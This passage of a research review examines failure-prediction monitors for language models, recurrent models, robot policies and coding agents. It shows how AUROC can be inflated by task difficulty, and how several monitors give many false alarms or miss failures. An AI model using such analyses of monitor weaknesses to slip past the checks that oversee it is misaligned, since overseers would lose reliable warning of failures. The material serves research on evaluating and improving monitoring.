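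The token count also weakens the case for HeadEntropy. HeadEntropy's lead of roughly 0.2 over token entropy on the Qwen3 models is the strongest evidence in these studies that internal measurements can improve on predictions made from the output alone. But token entropy is a weak baseline on those models. On MATH-500, the token count beat it by 0.13 for Qwen3-1.7B and by 0.10 for Qwen3-8B, so a fair test of whether internal measurements are needed has to compare them with both token entropy and the token count.

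Furuya and Tanimura also changed how much reasoning the model had to do. When they put part of a worked solution into Qwen3-4B's prompt, its accuracy rose and its average StALT fell. With the full solution in the prompt, the average returned almost to its original value, but only because more answers were correct and correct answers have higher StALT. Within the correct and incorrect answers separately, StALT kept falling as they supplied more of the solution. Fine-tuning the model on the solutions also raised accuracy slightly while StALT declined steadily.

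Higher StALT therefore accompanies correct answers under fixed conditions, but lower StALT can accompany higher accuracy when they change, so an alarm threshold set before fine-tuning would give more false alarms afterwards. Furuya and Tanimura interpret StALT as a sign of how much the model reasons internally, and its uneven performance across subjects is consistent with that. In Qwen3-0.6B, movement differed most between right and wrong answers in mathematics and the sciences, and much less in history and law, which depend more on recall. This gives some support to the hypothesis that particular measures predict particular failure modes, but the study sorted questions by subject and did not check whether each error came from faulty reasoning or missing knowledge.

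### One score for each question

These studies calculate AUROC across answers to different questions, so the results can't show whether a measure distinguishes failed from successful attempts at the same question. In the main HeadEntropy test, each model answered each question once and almost always chose the most likely next token.

Ostmeier and colleagues also tested trained HeadEntropy probes on answers sampled with more randomness. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC barely changed on trivia (from 0.92 to 0.91) but fell from 0.94 to 0.70 on the medical questions, where the model's accuracy dropped to 12%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The probe can therefore work on sampled answers for at least some datasets, but the test did not compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

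HalluGuard samples ten answers to a question and combines them into one score. Right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score, so its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5. The score could still help someone decide which questions to pass to a person.

StALT gives each response its own score. Furuya and Tanimura ran every evaluation five times and averaged the results over the runs. Grouping the responses by question instead would show whether StALT is higher for a model's correct answers than for its incorrect answers to the same question.

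## Can reachable or recoverable states give early warning of failure?

Measures that compare a system's present state with a specific kind of failure can give early warning of that failure, but with many false alarms. The size of the range of states a system can reach predicts failure less reliably. In language models, one common estimate of that size closely tracks answer length, and in robots, failure can accompany either an unusually narrow or an unusually wide range of actions.

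### The spread of sampled answers

The simplest way to estimate how far a language model can range from one question is to ask the question several times. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, sampled ten answers to each question and took the vector that a middle layer produced for the last token of each answer. Their measure, EigenScore, is roughly the logarithm of the volume that these vectors span:

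$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det\left(Z^\top J Z + \alpha I\right).$$

$K$ is the number of answers, the columns of $Z$ are the answers' vectors, and $J$ subtracts from each vector the mean of its own entries. The constant $\alpha$, set to 0.001, keeps the determinant above zero when answers coincide. For two vectors of length 1 at right angles, the determinant is 1 and the score is 0, ignoring $\alpha$. If the angle between them is 10 degrees, the determinant falls to 0.03 and the score to −1.75. A high score means that the answers differ, which counts as a sign of error.

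EigenScore is in effect a sampled estimate of a reachable set's volume, with random token choices as the allowed disturbances, and it shares the weaknesses of volume as a measure. Because the formula does not subtract the average answer, doubling the length of every vector adds 1.39 to the score even if the answers agree equally well. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also gets a low score. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce such overconfident errors by clipping the highest and lowest 0.2% of activations, but this raised the AUROC by at most 0.018.

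In the original tests on LLaMA-7B, EigenScore reached an AUROC of 0.804 on conversational questions about a passage. Perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to its own answer, reached 0.641. On short trivia questions, perplexity was slightly better (0.836 against 0.827 for EigenScore).

Later comparisons are less favourable. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested EigenScore on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with three sets of questions. When a language model judged the answers in place of a word-overlap rule, EigenScore's average AUROC fell from 0.763 to 0.686 on Llama and from 0.817 to 0.656 on Mistral. The judge's verdicts were also much closer to those of human annotators. With five example answers in the prompt, the judge's labels gave these averages:

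| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in their lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, and on each model at least one simple length score did slightly better than EigenScore. Semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups, also did better on both models. Disagreement in meaning is apparently a better guide to error than the volume of the internal vectors, which EigenScore measures.

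Like HalluGuard, EigenScore gives one score to the whole set of answers to a question, so it cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones. *D-Score* (2026) proposes scoring a single text from one pass through the model, arguing that false statements can spread the path of hidden states over more directions.

### States that training never visited

Recurrent language models on long inputs show why the location of a state can matter more than the size of the reachable set. Mamba-2 compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. Each layer has several heads, and each head updates its part of the state by

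$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old state that the head keeps, and $B_t x_t$ is what it adds for the new token. With the inputs fixed, the Jacobian of this update is just $\alpha_t$ times the identity matrix, so small differences within a head can never grow. This guarantee covers only a single head, because the inputs to later layers depend on the states of earlier ones.

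Mamba-2 nevertheless fails on long texts. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hid a five-digit number in a text and asked Mamba-2 models of different sizes to repeat it. All but the smallest were almost perfect up to about 8,000 tokens, but did poorly or failed completely beyond 16,000, even when the number was close to the end of the text.

*Stuffed Mamba* attributes the failure to the model forgetting too little. In one layer, three of the first eight heads kept more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of about −0.0000004 per token. Old contributions accumulate and interfere with retrieving new ones. Past the training length, the mean and variance of some heads' states changed sharply, mostly because of a few outlying entries. The paper's original title called this *state collapse*. Chen, Zhang and colleagues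 measured it on text containing only line breaks, so the effect may differ on ordinary text.

They also made the model forget more without retraining it. Multiplying $\alpha_t$ by 0.9999 at every token cuts a contribution from 20,000 tokens earlier to 14% of what it would have been. Doing this and inserting new tokens more weakly reduced the loss on long texts but made the model somewhat worse on short ones. A model trained on 512-token texts was good at forgetting early in training and became worse at it as training went on. They conclude that its state was large enough to store short texts whole, so it could do well in training without forgetting.

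Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, propose a broader explanation, the *unexplored states hypothesis*. It holds that recurrent models fail on long texts because they reach kinds of states they never encountered in training. In a small Mamba-2 model, the standard deviation of the state's entries almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192.

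To test the hypothesis, they trained three Mamba-2 models for 100 extra steps, about 0.02% of the original training, and changed only the model's starting state for each text. They then ran the models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Starting state in the extra training | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of fixed size | Slightly better | Still fails | Still fails |
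| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
| Final state of a different text | Works | Works | Works |
| Final state of the previous part of the same text | Works | Works | Works |

The repair worked better when the starting states more closely resembled states the model reaches in use. Starting from the end of an unrelated text worked about as well as continuing the same text, so training on long texts was unnecessary. After 500 steps of this training, models trained on 2,000-token texts could handle texts of 128,000 tokens. The repaired model's state was larger than the original's at almost every position, so an alarm triggered by large states would give false warnings about the repaired model.

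The two explanations are compatible. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared a model's next-token probabilities given a whole text with those given only the recent part. In failing models, the earliest tokens still had a strong effect thousands of tokens later, and the repair weakened this effect. Exposure to realistic states may therefore work partly by teaching the model to forget.

These experiments are good evidence about why some models fail beyond a certain length. It is less clear where failure begins relative to the training length, because the papers give different training lengths for Mamba-2 (about 8,000 and 2,048 tokens). Neither paper tests whether, among texts of the same length, the model does worst on those that take its state furthest from the states it reached in training.

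### A learned tube around offensive text

A backward reachable tube avoids the ambiguity of size because its definition includes the failure. Applying it to neural networks requires a way to mark failure in a *latent space*, the space of a network's internal vectors. A collision can be defined as a distance of zero, but no such formula defines a spilled drink, so a trained classifier has to recognise it. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy applied reachability analysis to high-dimensional latent spaces in robotics. Karnik and Bansal build on that work in BRT-Align, their method for language models.

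BRT-Align defines failure with a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability $c$ that the text so far is offensive, and the failure score is $\ell = 0.5 - c$. A score of zero or less counts as failure. A small network then learns to predict, from the layer-20 vector $z_t$ of the latest token, the lowest score from that point to the end:

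$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \ge t} \ell(z_\tau).$$

Suppose the scores for four successive tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The correct values of $V$ are −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.1, so a perfect monitor would raise an alarm two tokens before the text becomes offensive. Karnik and Bansal also trained a simpler version to predict only the final score. Its target here would be 0.1 at every token, so it would raise no alarm.

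Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always picks its most likely token, so the value function $V$ describes the one continuation the model will produce, not a worst case over inputs. Their tube is the set of states whose continuation turns offensive.

They tested five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. The tube version first flagged offensive responses at token 7 to 12 on average, depending on the model, and the simpler version at token 10 to 29. The paper's tables do not give the position at which the offensive words begin, so the reported lead of 7 to 10 tokens is hard to check. On Llama2-7b, the monitors compared as follows:

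| Monitor | Offensive responses flagged | Inoffensive responses left alone |
|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align, tube version | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| BRT-Align, final score only | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| SAP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |

SAP encloses safe responses in a many-sided region of the latent space, and RE-Control learns to predict a safety reward. Both are very weak baselines in this comparison, since one flags nearly everything and the other flags nothing. Poorly chosen alarm thresholds could produce both results, so comparing AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would have been fairer. A predictor that uses only the prompt would also be a useful baseline, because some prompts make offensive replies more likely.

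The tube version's extra false alarms may come partly from judging each alarm by the classifier's label for the finished text. An alarm in the four-token example would count as false, although the text was offensive for a while. False alarms matter because most responses are harmless. If about 14% of responses were offensive, as with Llama2-7b on one set of test prompts, only about 39% of the tube version's flags would be correct.

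### One vector as the state and one classifier as the judge

BRT-Align assumes that the layer-20 vector can stand in for the full state, the key-value cache. If two texts lead to nearly the same vector and only one turns offensive, the network can at best predict a value in between. Its output is then an estimate of risk, and a value below zero does not make an offensive response inevitable, although the theory claims it does. The false alarms on Llama2-7b confirm this, since a quarter of the inoffensive responses received values below zero.

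The assumption that the tweet classifier can define failure is harder to defend, because offensive language and harmful content overlap only partly. Polite instructions for making a poison are harmful but not offensive, and a history of racism may quote slurs without doing harm. One of the three test sets, UltraSafety, consists of harmful requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. The classifier rated only 0.4% to 4% of the five models' responses to it as offensive. The models may have refused almost every request, but it is at least as likely that the classifier missed politely worded harmful answers. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their tests leave out harms such as misinformation.

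Changing the internal vector partly tests whether the learned value matters for the outcome. When the value fell below a threshold, Karnik and Bansal tried random changes to the vector and kept the one with the highest predicted value. Across the five models, this made 54% to 85% of otherwise offensive responses inoffensive, compared with 12% to 48% for SAP and RE-Control. But in Qwen2-1.5B the changes could have a length of up to 100, while the longest layer-20 vector measured in that model had a length of 80. A change that large may make a response inoffensive simply by disrupting it, and the study has no comparison with randomly chosen changes of the same size. Steered responses, such as one that asked readers to imagine being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm", also tended to fit their prompts less well.

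### The point of no return

In a robot simulator, researchers can measure whether success is still reachable without a value function or a text classifier. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* does this for OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, on ten household tasks with 50 starting positions each. The procedure has five steps:

1. Let the model control the robot, always taking its most likely action, and save the full state of the simulator at every step.
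2. In each failed run, select moments within 40 steps of an alarm or of a sudden rise in the predicted risk.
3. Restore the simulator to each of these moments and run four continuations up to the time limit, this time with randomly sampled actions.
4. Record the share of continuations that succeed as the *recoverability* of that state.
5. Find the earliest selected moment from which recoverability stays at or below 0.1. This is the *point of no return*. With four continuations, it means that none succeed.

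Restoring the simulator is enough because OpenVLA uses only the current camera image and the instruction at each step. This method measures reachability from behaviour, with the model's own random choices as the allowed inputs. Examining 838 moments in 51 failed runs took 3,509 continuations.

Four continuations give only a coarse estimate of the chance of recovery. If the true chance is 25%, all four will still fail 32% of the time, which is why the definition also requires continuations from later moments to fail. The result also depends on the time limit, since only 0.2% of continuations succeeded with fewer than 100 steps left, compared with about 20% with 200 steps left. Random actions can also free a stuck robot or make it drop an object. The point of no return therefore applies only to this model under these conditions, and another controller might still complete the task.

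The monitor in the study is a probe. It averages features of the model's activity over 40 steps and predicts whether the run will fail. The researchers tested it on runs that they had kept out of its training:

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median lead before that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
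| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Many warnings came while the robot could still recover, but the threshold that caught 88% of failures in time also interrupted most successful runs. The gradual rise in predicted risk was more informative than sudden jumps, which were of little use because 83% of them came after recoverability had already dropped to 0.1 or below.

Before the point of no return, the probe separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79). Much of this could come from recognising the task. The probe reads the model's first layer, averaged over the parts that represent the camera image, and the image usually shows which task the robot is doing. The model's success rate ranged from 12% on one task to 80% on another, and scoring each run by its task's overall failure rate would give an AUROC of about 0.70 over all 500 runs. This figure is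 not exactly comparable with the probe's because the two cover different sets of runs.

Results look much better when a study measures time back from the recorded failure. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. Within failed runs, their probe separated the last 15 steps before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. The test runs repeated the tasks, starting positions and random seed of the training runs, and the AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera image was shifted instead of partly covered. The failure may also have become unavoidable before those 15 steps began. On undisturbed runs, the same probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run, so it was not a practical alarm despite its very high AUROC.

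### Freezing, drifting and phantom grasps

A useful warning would also indicate what is going wrong, since a frozen robot and an erratic one need different responses. *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures three properties of a robot's recent behaviour over a sliding window. The first is *action entropy*, which is high when the actions are varied. The second is the *mutual information* between consecutive actions, meaning how much each action reveals about the next. The third is the mutual information between each action and the accompanying change in the robot's observations. A robot that keeps repeating one movement has low action entropy. If it chooses every movement at random, action entropy is high, but no action helps to predict the next.

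Yang and colleagues labelled 20 examples of each of three kinds of failure. For each kind, they examined two of the measures around the time their detector raised an alarm. A dash marks a measure they did not examine for that kind.

| Failure mode | Action entropy | Link between successive actions | Link between actions and observed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze: the robot stalls | Falls | Falls | – |
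| Drift: it abandons its goal and moves erratically | Rises | Falls | – |
| Phantom grasp: it acts as if holding an object it never grasped | – | Falls | Falls |

Action entropy reflects how widely the robot's recent actions range, so it is similar to the size of a reachable set, although none of these measures is itself a reachable set or a Jacobian. It falls when the robot freezes and rises when it drifts, so a rule that flags only high values would miss the freezes, and one that flags only low values would miss the drifts. This is evidence against a single general score where risk always lies in the same direction, and it supports the hypothesis that particular measures go with particular failure modes.

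The support is limited, because the detector bases its alarms on these same three measures. We would therefore expect some shift at the moment of the alarm, but not know in advance which measure shifts in which kind of failure. Because of the dashes, we also can't tell whether a freeze looks different from a phantom grasp on all three measures. A stronger test would be to identify the failure mode of new runs from the measures alone. Yang and colleagues also compare some alarms with visible events, such as a cup nearly tipping over, but not with a point of no return.

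As a general failure detector, Tri-Info is most useful when conditions change. On the models and tasks it was trained on, its average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.91 for the SAFE probe. When both were trained on one robot model and tested on a newer one without new failure labels, Tri-Info's balanced accuracy was 0.90 and SAFE's was 0.50, which is chance. SAFE's AUROC in that test was 0.64, so part of its drop came from an alarm threshold that no longer suited the new model. Yang and colleagues did adapt Tri-Info to each new model, using unlabelled runs to refit the network that compresses the internal vectors.

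Another version of the detector replaced the internal vectors with signals visible from outside, the executed actions and the robot's joint positions. On familiar models, its average balanced accuracy was almost the same (0.880 against 0.881 with internal vectors). On new models and robots it was 0.794 against 0.865, so access to the network's internals clearly improved the detector only there.

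## Do the measures read the attempt, or only how hard the task is?

Most of the AUROCs in the last two sections were calculated from attempts at many different tasks, so they may be high only because hard tasks produce both more failures and different values of the internal measures. In the few studies that compare failed and successful attempts by the same system at the same task, the measures predict failure much less well, especially early in an attempt. No published study appears to have made this comparison for a Jacobian or for the size of a reachable set.

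### How a predictor can ignore the attempt and still score 0.9

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor never looks at an attempt. It gives every attempt at the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a risk of 0.9. With ten failures and ten successes in total, there are 100 pairs to compare:

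| Failed attempt at | Successful attempt at | Pairs | Which gets the higher risk score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | The failure |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | The success |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tie |

Each tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.900. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.500.

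The same count works for any predictor. Let $F_u$ and $S_u$ be the numbers of failures and successes at task $u$, and let $w$ be the share of all pairs that come from a single task. Then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}, \qquad w = \frac{\sum_u F_u S_u}{\left(\sum_u F_u\right)\left(\sum_u S_u\right)},$$

where $A_{\text{within}}$ is the AUROC over same-task pairs and $A_{\text{cross}}$ the AUROC over the rest. In the example, $w$ is 0.18 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82, or 0.988.

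The weight $w$ shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. With 250 tasks of each kind, the predictor's pooled AUROC is still 0.900, but $w$ is only about 0.0007. If the cross-task part stayed the same, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would add less than 0.0004 to the pooled AUROC. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that a pooled AUROC contains no same-task comparisons when there is only one attempt per task, which makes $w$ zero.

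A high pooled AUROC doesn't show whether a monitor detects failing attempts or only recognises hard tasks. Either kind of monitor would rank most pairs of attempts from different tasks correctly.

Pooling several models adds a similar problem, because a predictor can score above chance just by ranking strong models above weak ones. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, predicted success from an agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.715.

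### How far difficulty alone goes

A *difficulty baseline* predicts whether an attempt will succeed from how hard the task is, without using any data from the attempt. Bulut built one for 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems, scoring each answer by how often the model's other answers to the same problem were right. Its AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other answer. On 64 graduate-level science questions that a Llama model had answered 256 times each, the AUROC was 0.917.

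Published probes of reasoning models score between 0.79 and 0.95, so difficulty alone could produce many of their results. For example, in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) predicted partway through the reasoning whether maths answers would be correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. They found that the internal paths of correct and incorrect solutions are similar at first and diverge late. This suggests that some of the information concerns the attempt, but we can't tell how much without a difficulty baseline.

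Bulut's baseline leaves out an attempt's own result, which is right for pooled comparisons but misleading within a task. Suppose a model solves a task in nine of ten attempts. For each successful attempt, eight of the other nine succeeded, while for the failed attempt, all nine did. The baseline therefore rates the failure as more likely to succeed than any of the successes, and its within-task AUROC is exactly 0. Within a task, the baseline has to give every attempt the same score.

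Some studies control for difficulty more coarsely. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) sorted maths problems by their official difficulty level and compared a probe with a model's own verdict on each answer. The probe had the higher AUROC in all 15 combinations of model and level, by 0.021 to 0.188, so its advantage is not confined to easy problems. But a model's success rate can vary widely between problems at the same level, so this comparison does not separate differences between attempts from differences in difficulty.

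### The first tokens of a maths answer

Bulut also tested whether measures taken from the start of an answer improve on a difficulty baseline. Two small reasoning models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, each attempted 89 problems from the MATH benchmark once. The baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts from its text, and which model was answering. Bulut then added fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens. Most of them describe the model's output probabilities, such as their average entropy and how much they change from one token to the next. Others describe the final layer's vector and how it moves.

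Bulut fixed the analysis in advance and ran it once, on 17 problems reserved for it. Adding the extra summaries raised the AUROC for eventual success from 0.828 to 0.853, a gain of 0.026 before rounding (95% confidence interval −0.054 to +0.167). On a second outcome, whether the model could usually solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, adding them lowered the AUROC by 0.090 (−0.213 to +0.033).

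The first interval is compatible with anything from slightly worse prediction to nearly perfect prediction, since the largest possible gain over 0.828 is 0.172. The test had only 33 runs. The baseline was already perfect on the 16 runs by Gemma-4, so most of the room for improvement was in the 17 by Ministral-3.

The test also provides little evidence about Jacobians or reachable sets, because the fifteen summaries describe only where the state went and what the model was likely to write next.

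Bulut's second analysis is more informative because it compares many answers to the same problem. In 2025 Joey David reported that, after only four tokens of a maths answer, a probe could predict whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut reconstructed this probe using a public collection of 128 MATH problems, with 256 answers to each by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. With answers to all the problems pooled, the AUROC was 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare, the within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527), which is close to chance, and it stayed there at nine later points up to token 512.

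The pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 after 16 tokens and stayed between about 0.55 and 0.58 after that. If the probe had detected answers going wrong, its AUROC should have risen as the answers developed. The fall suggests that the earliest vectors still contain traces of the problem's text, which fade as the model writes.

A probe trained on answers pooled across problems could miss a signal within problems, so Bulut trained another after subtracting each problem's average vector. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32, and between 0.52 and 0.54 later. Separate probes for each problem did much better on three of the 22 problems, reaching 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. On two of these, wrong answers were four to six times shorter than right ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. This fits the hypothesis that particular measures predict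 particular failure modes. But the three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, and Bulut ran these checks after seeing the main results.

### Repeated attempts by agents

An agent's run lasts longer than a maths answer and gives researchers more to measure, including tool calls, error messages and repeated actions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed five sets of runs in which agents attempted the same tasks several times. Four sets cover coding tasks, and the fifth, LiveClawBench, covers ten domains.

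| Source of the runs | Model | Tasks | Runs | Model–task pairs with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama-3 models | 3,591 | 80,036 | 22.0% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 | 27.6% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 134 | 6,834 | 21.9% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 500 | 5,000 | 40.6% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 5,000 | 34.8% |

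Over 99.93% of the pairs behind a pooled AUROC compare different tasks or different models. The team trained predictors on the text and behaviour of the first few turns, a turn being one message or action by the agent. The results for SWE-agent were:

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
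| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only how often the model fails the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Anyone who chose among these predictors by pooled AUROC would pick the last one, which is useless for deciding whether to stop a run.

Published monitors did no better early on. EarlyEval reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had started its attempt, but its within-task AUROC after one step was between 0.49 and 0.52. Automata reached 0.507 after one turn on SWE-agent.

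The way Automata was tested can also leak the answer. Its designers measured it after fixed fractions of each run, such as 25%. A monitor can't locate the 25% mark during a run because it depends on the run's final length, and that length alone predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.614. Automata's AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark, but 0.566 at a fixed turn by which about the same amount of the run had been observed.

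Of these measures, the hidden-state probes come closest to measuring internal dynamics. For the models in the last two rows of the first table, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fed the recorded tokens through each model again and saved the latest token's vector at four layers, after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Linear probes on these vectors had an average within-task AUROC of 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6. Only one of the Qwen3.6 probes, with an AUROC of 0.551, was significantly better than chance after correction for the number of tests.

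Probes on the vectors could identify the software repository almost perfectly and could also recover the length of the run. Three simple measures of length beat the best Laguna-XS.2 probe on pooled AUROC at every point tested, by 0.029 to 0.093, but they were also at chance within tasks.

The Laguna-XS.2 data rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not one of 0.53. The result also covers only what a linear probe can extract from a single vector. The largest singular value of a Jacobian is a nonlinear function of the state, so it could in principle predict failure where these probes do not.

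### Late signals and weak agents

Prediction improves later in a run. In the 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Both figures cover the same runs, so the rise does not come from short runs dropping out. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also point to FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that raises no alarms in the first 20 steps and then stops unpromising runs. It reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4%, with false alarms on 5% of the successful runs.

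Failures are also easier to predict in weaker agents. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.66. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. On SWE-rebench, where the agent ran on a much stronger model than the ones SWE-agent used, the within-task AUROC stayed at chance from the second turn to the twentieth. The models also differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause. If the pattern holds, current monitors will be least useful for the strongest agents, which people most want to use.

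### Stopping runs or choosing tasks

A weak signal might still be worth acting on if stopping a run saves enough tokens for another. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each step, a policy picks a task and draws one of that task's recorded runs at random. The replayed run uses as many tokens as the original and has the same result. If a monitor stops the run after five turns, only the tokens used so far count against the budget, but the run produces no solution. The score is the number of different tasks solved before the budget runs out.

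With two million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved an average of 53.0 tasks when it attempted them in turn, and 162.0 when an adaptive policy favoured tasks with a high chance of success per token. A fixed ranking based on how often the other model solved each task did slightly better, at 166.6, and a policy using Qwen3.6's true success rates reached 172.9. The ranking transfers well because the same tasks tend to be hard for both models; their success rates have a correlation of 0.86. These gains are somewhat overstated because the policies used each task's average token use across all recorded runs, which would not be available for a new task.

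Stopping runs did not help in tests on 250 tasks with Laguna-XS.2. Adding a monitor to the adaptive policy reduced the average number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but none of these reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. A policy that only stopped runs, without choosing tasks, solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer tasks than the adaptive policy.

In simulations of monitors with different within-task AUROCs, stopping runs became worthwhile at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens and about 0.93 with five million. If the monitor's errors fell mainly on hard tasks, it needed 0.90 to 1.00, far above the 0.50 to 0.55 of the early monitors.

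On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of two to ten million tokens, though it did at 25 million. This is probably because a small budget can go entirely to tasks the agent nearly always solves, which leaves few failures to stop. These thresholds apply to one way of using a monitor, where a failure only wastes tokens. A less accurate monitor might be useful if a failed run could delete files or damage a robot.

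Knowing which tasks are hard is also useful within ordinary question answering. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four measures of how certain a model is of its next token. In all five models tested, every measure was better at ranking questions by how often the model solves them than at ranking right answers above wrong ones to the same question. The measures indicated difficulty early in an answer, while the weaker information they gave about correctness was concentrated near the end.

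Zhou and colleagues then used early certainty to decide how many answers to sample and late certainty to weight the votes. This method was 79.54% accurate and used 17.6% as many tokens as a majority vote over 256 answers per question, which was 78.71% accurate. The reduction in tokens comes from early certainty, which is a task-level signal.

### Two answers to the same question

The clearest evidence that early internal states can reflect the attempt comes from a looped model. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, gave logic puzzles to Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. Kirin trained a probe on the states from all four loops over the first 48 tokens and tested it on answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. On a first set of 599 questions, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515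 for the probabilities the model gave to those tokens.

Much of this advantage disappeared on a second set of 1,164 questions, when the comparison included simple facts about each question, such as the number of proof steps. Those facts and the token probabilities together scored 0.681, and the probe scored 0.683. Combining all three gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the gain just included zero.

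Kirin then took 73 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The probe gave the right answer the better score in 74% of them (interval 64% to 83%). Question difficulty can't explain this, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

However, a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75% without access to the model's states. The probe's success also seems to depend on which answer concludes first. In a larger set of 237 pairs, it correctly ranked 76% of those in which the wrong answer went on to state its conclusion before the right one, but only 52% of the others. So the probe may mostly detect answers that are about to conclude too soon, like the short wrong answers in Bulut's data. It ranked 53% of pairs correctly on grade-school maths and 57% on another version of the model, and both intervals included 50%.

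Results for code are similar. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found that predictors of program correctness transfer between benchmarks largely because they identify problems on which the model tends to fail. The predictors had limited ability to rank programs written for the same problem.

### Hard problems, lost attempts and near misses

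You can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the problem was too hard or the attempt went badly. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) separated the two by restarting two Qwen3 models from many points in their own wrong answers to maths problems. At each point they recorded the share of continuations that reached the right answer. If that share never rose above 10%, even when the model started from the problem alone, they counted the problem as beyond the model. Some attempts started out recoverable but passed a step after which the share stayed at or below 10%, like the robots' point of no return in the previous section. In the rest, the near misses, the model could still have recovered late in the answer.

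A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, slightly above the 0.78 and 0.77 of a classifier that used only features of the text. But for the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the attempts that had passed a point of no return, and 47% of the near misses, as probably correct.

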